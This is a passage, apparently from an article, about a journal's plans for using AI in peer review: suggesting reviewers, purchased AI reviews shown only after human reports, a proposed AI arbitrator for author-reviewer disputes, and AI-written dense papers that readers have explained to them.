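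AI could be especially useful for finding reviewers, which half of the journal's first listed papers still lacked in October. Existing software relies partly on who cites whom, so it may miss the connection between groups that study the same thing under different names. A language model might find that connection. It might have identified the physicist who supported Wentworth's choice of variables even if nobody had passed the post on. If the model suggests the wrong person, the editor can ignore the suggestion.

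The journal may also buy an AI review of each paper from a specialist service for about $30. Reviewers would see it only after filing their own reports, as with other reviewers' reports. Otherwise they might adopt the AI's list of concerns instead of forming their own view. The organizers accept that this wastes some time, since reviewers may miss a problem the AI has already found. The delay seems worth it for conceptual papers. If the AI reviews have the weaknesses people saw at AAAI, a reviewer who read one first might spend a whole report on small errors and never ask whether the paper matters.

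The organizers are also watching a more radical proposal from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu, in which authors and reviewers try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. Allen-Zhu and Xu argue that judging a dispute in which both sides have made their case is much easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. An arbitrator could probably have settled whether MIRI's lemma applied an inequality to the wrong kind of quantity. The organizers think it would help less with disputes about importance, because these depend on experience that people find hard to put into words.

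AI systems may change the form of papers. Riedel imagines researchers explaining their ideas to an AI in conversation, the AI writing a dense document with every reference and uncertainty marked, and readers asking their own AI systems to explain it to them. Each reader would get a tailored distillation, and authors and readers would do much less of the interpretive labour. But two reviewers could judge different explanations of the same idea. If one explanation left out an assumption, the reviewer reading the other would have no way to notice, so both reviewers would still need to check their objections against a single text that the author stands behind.
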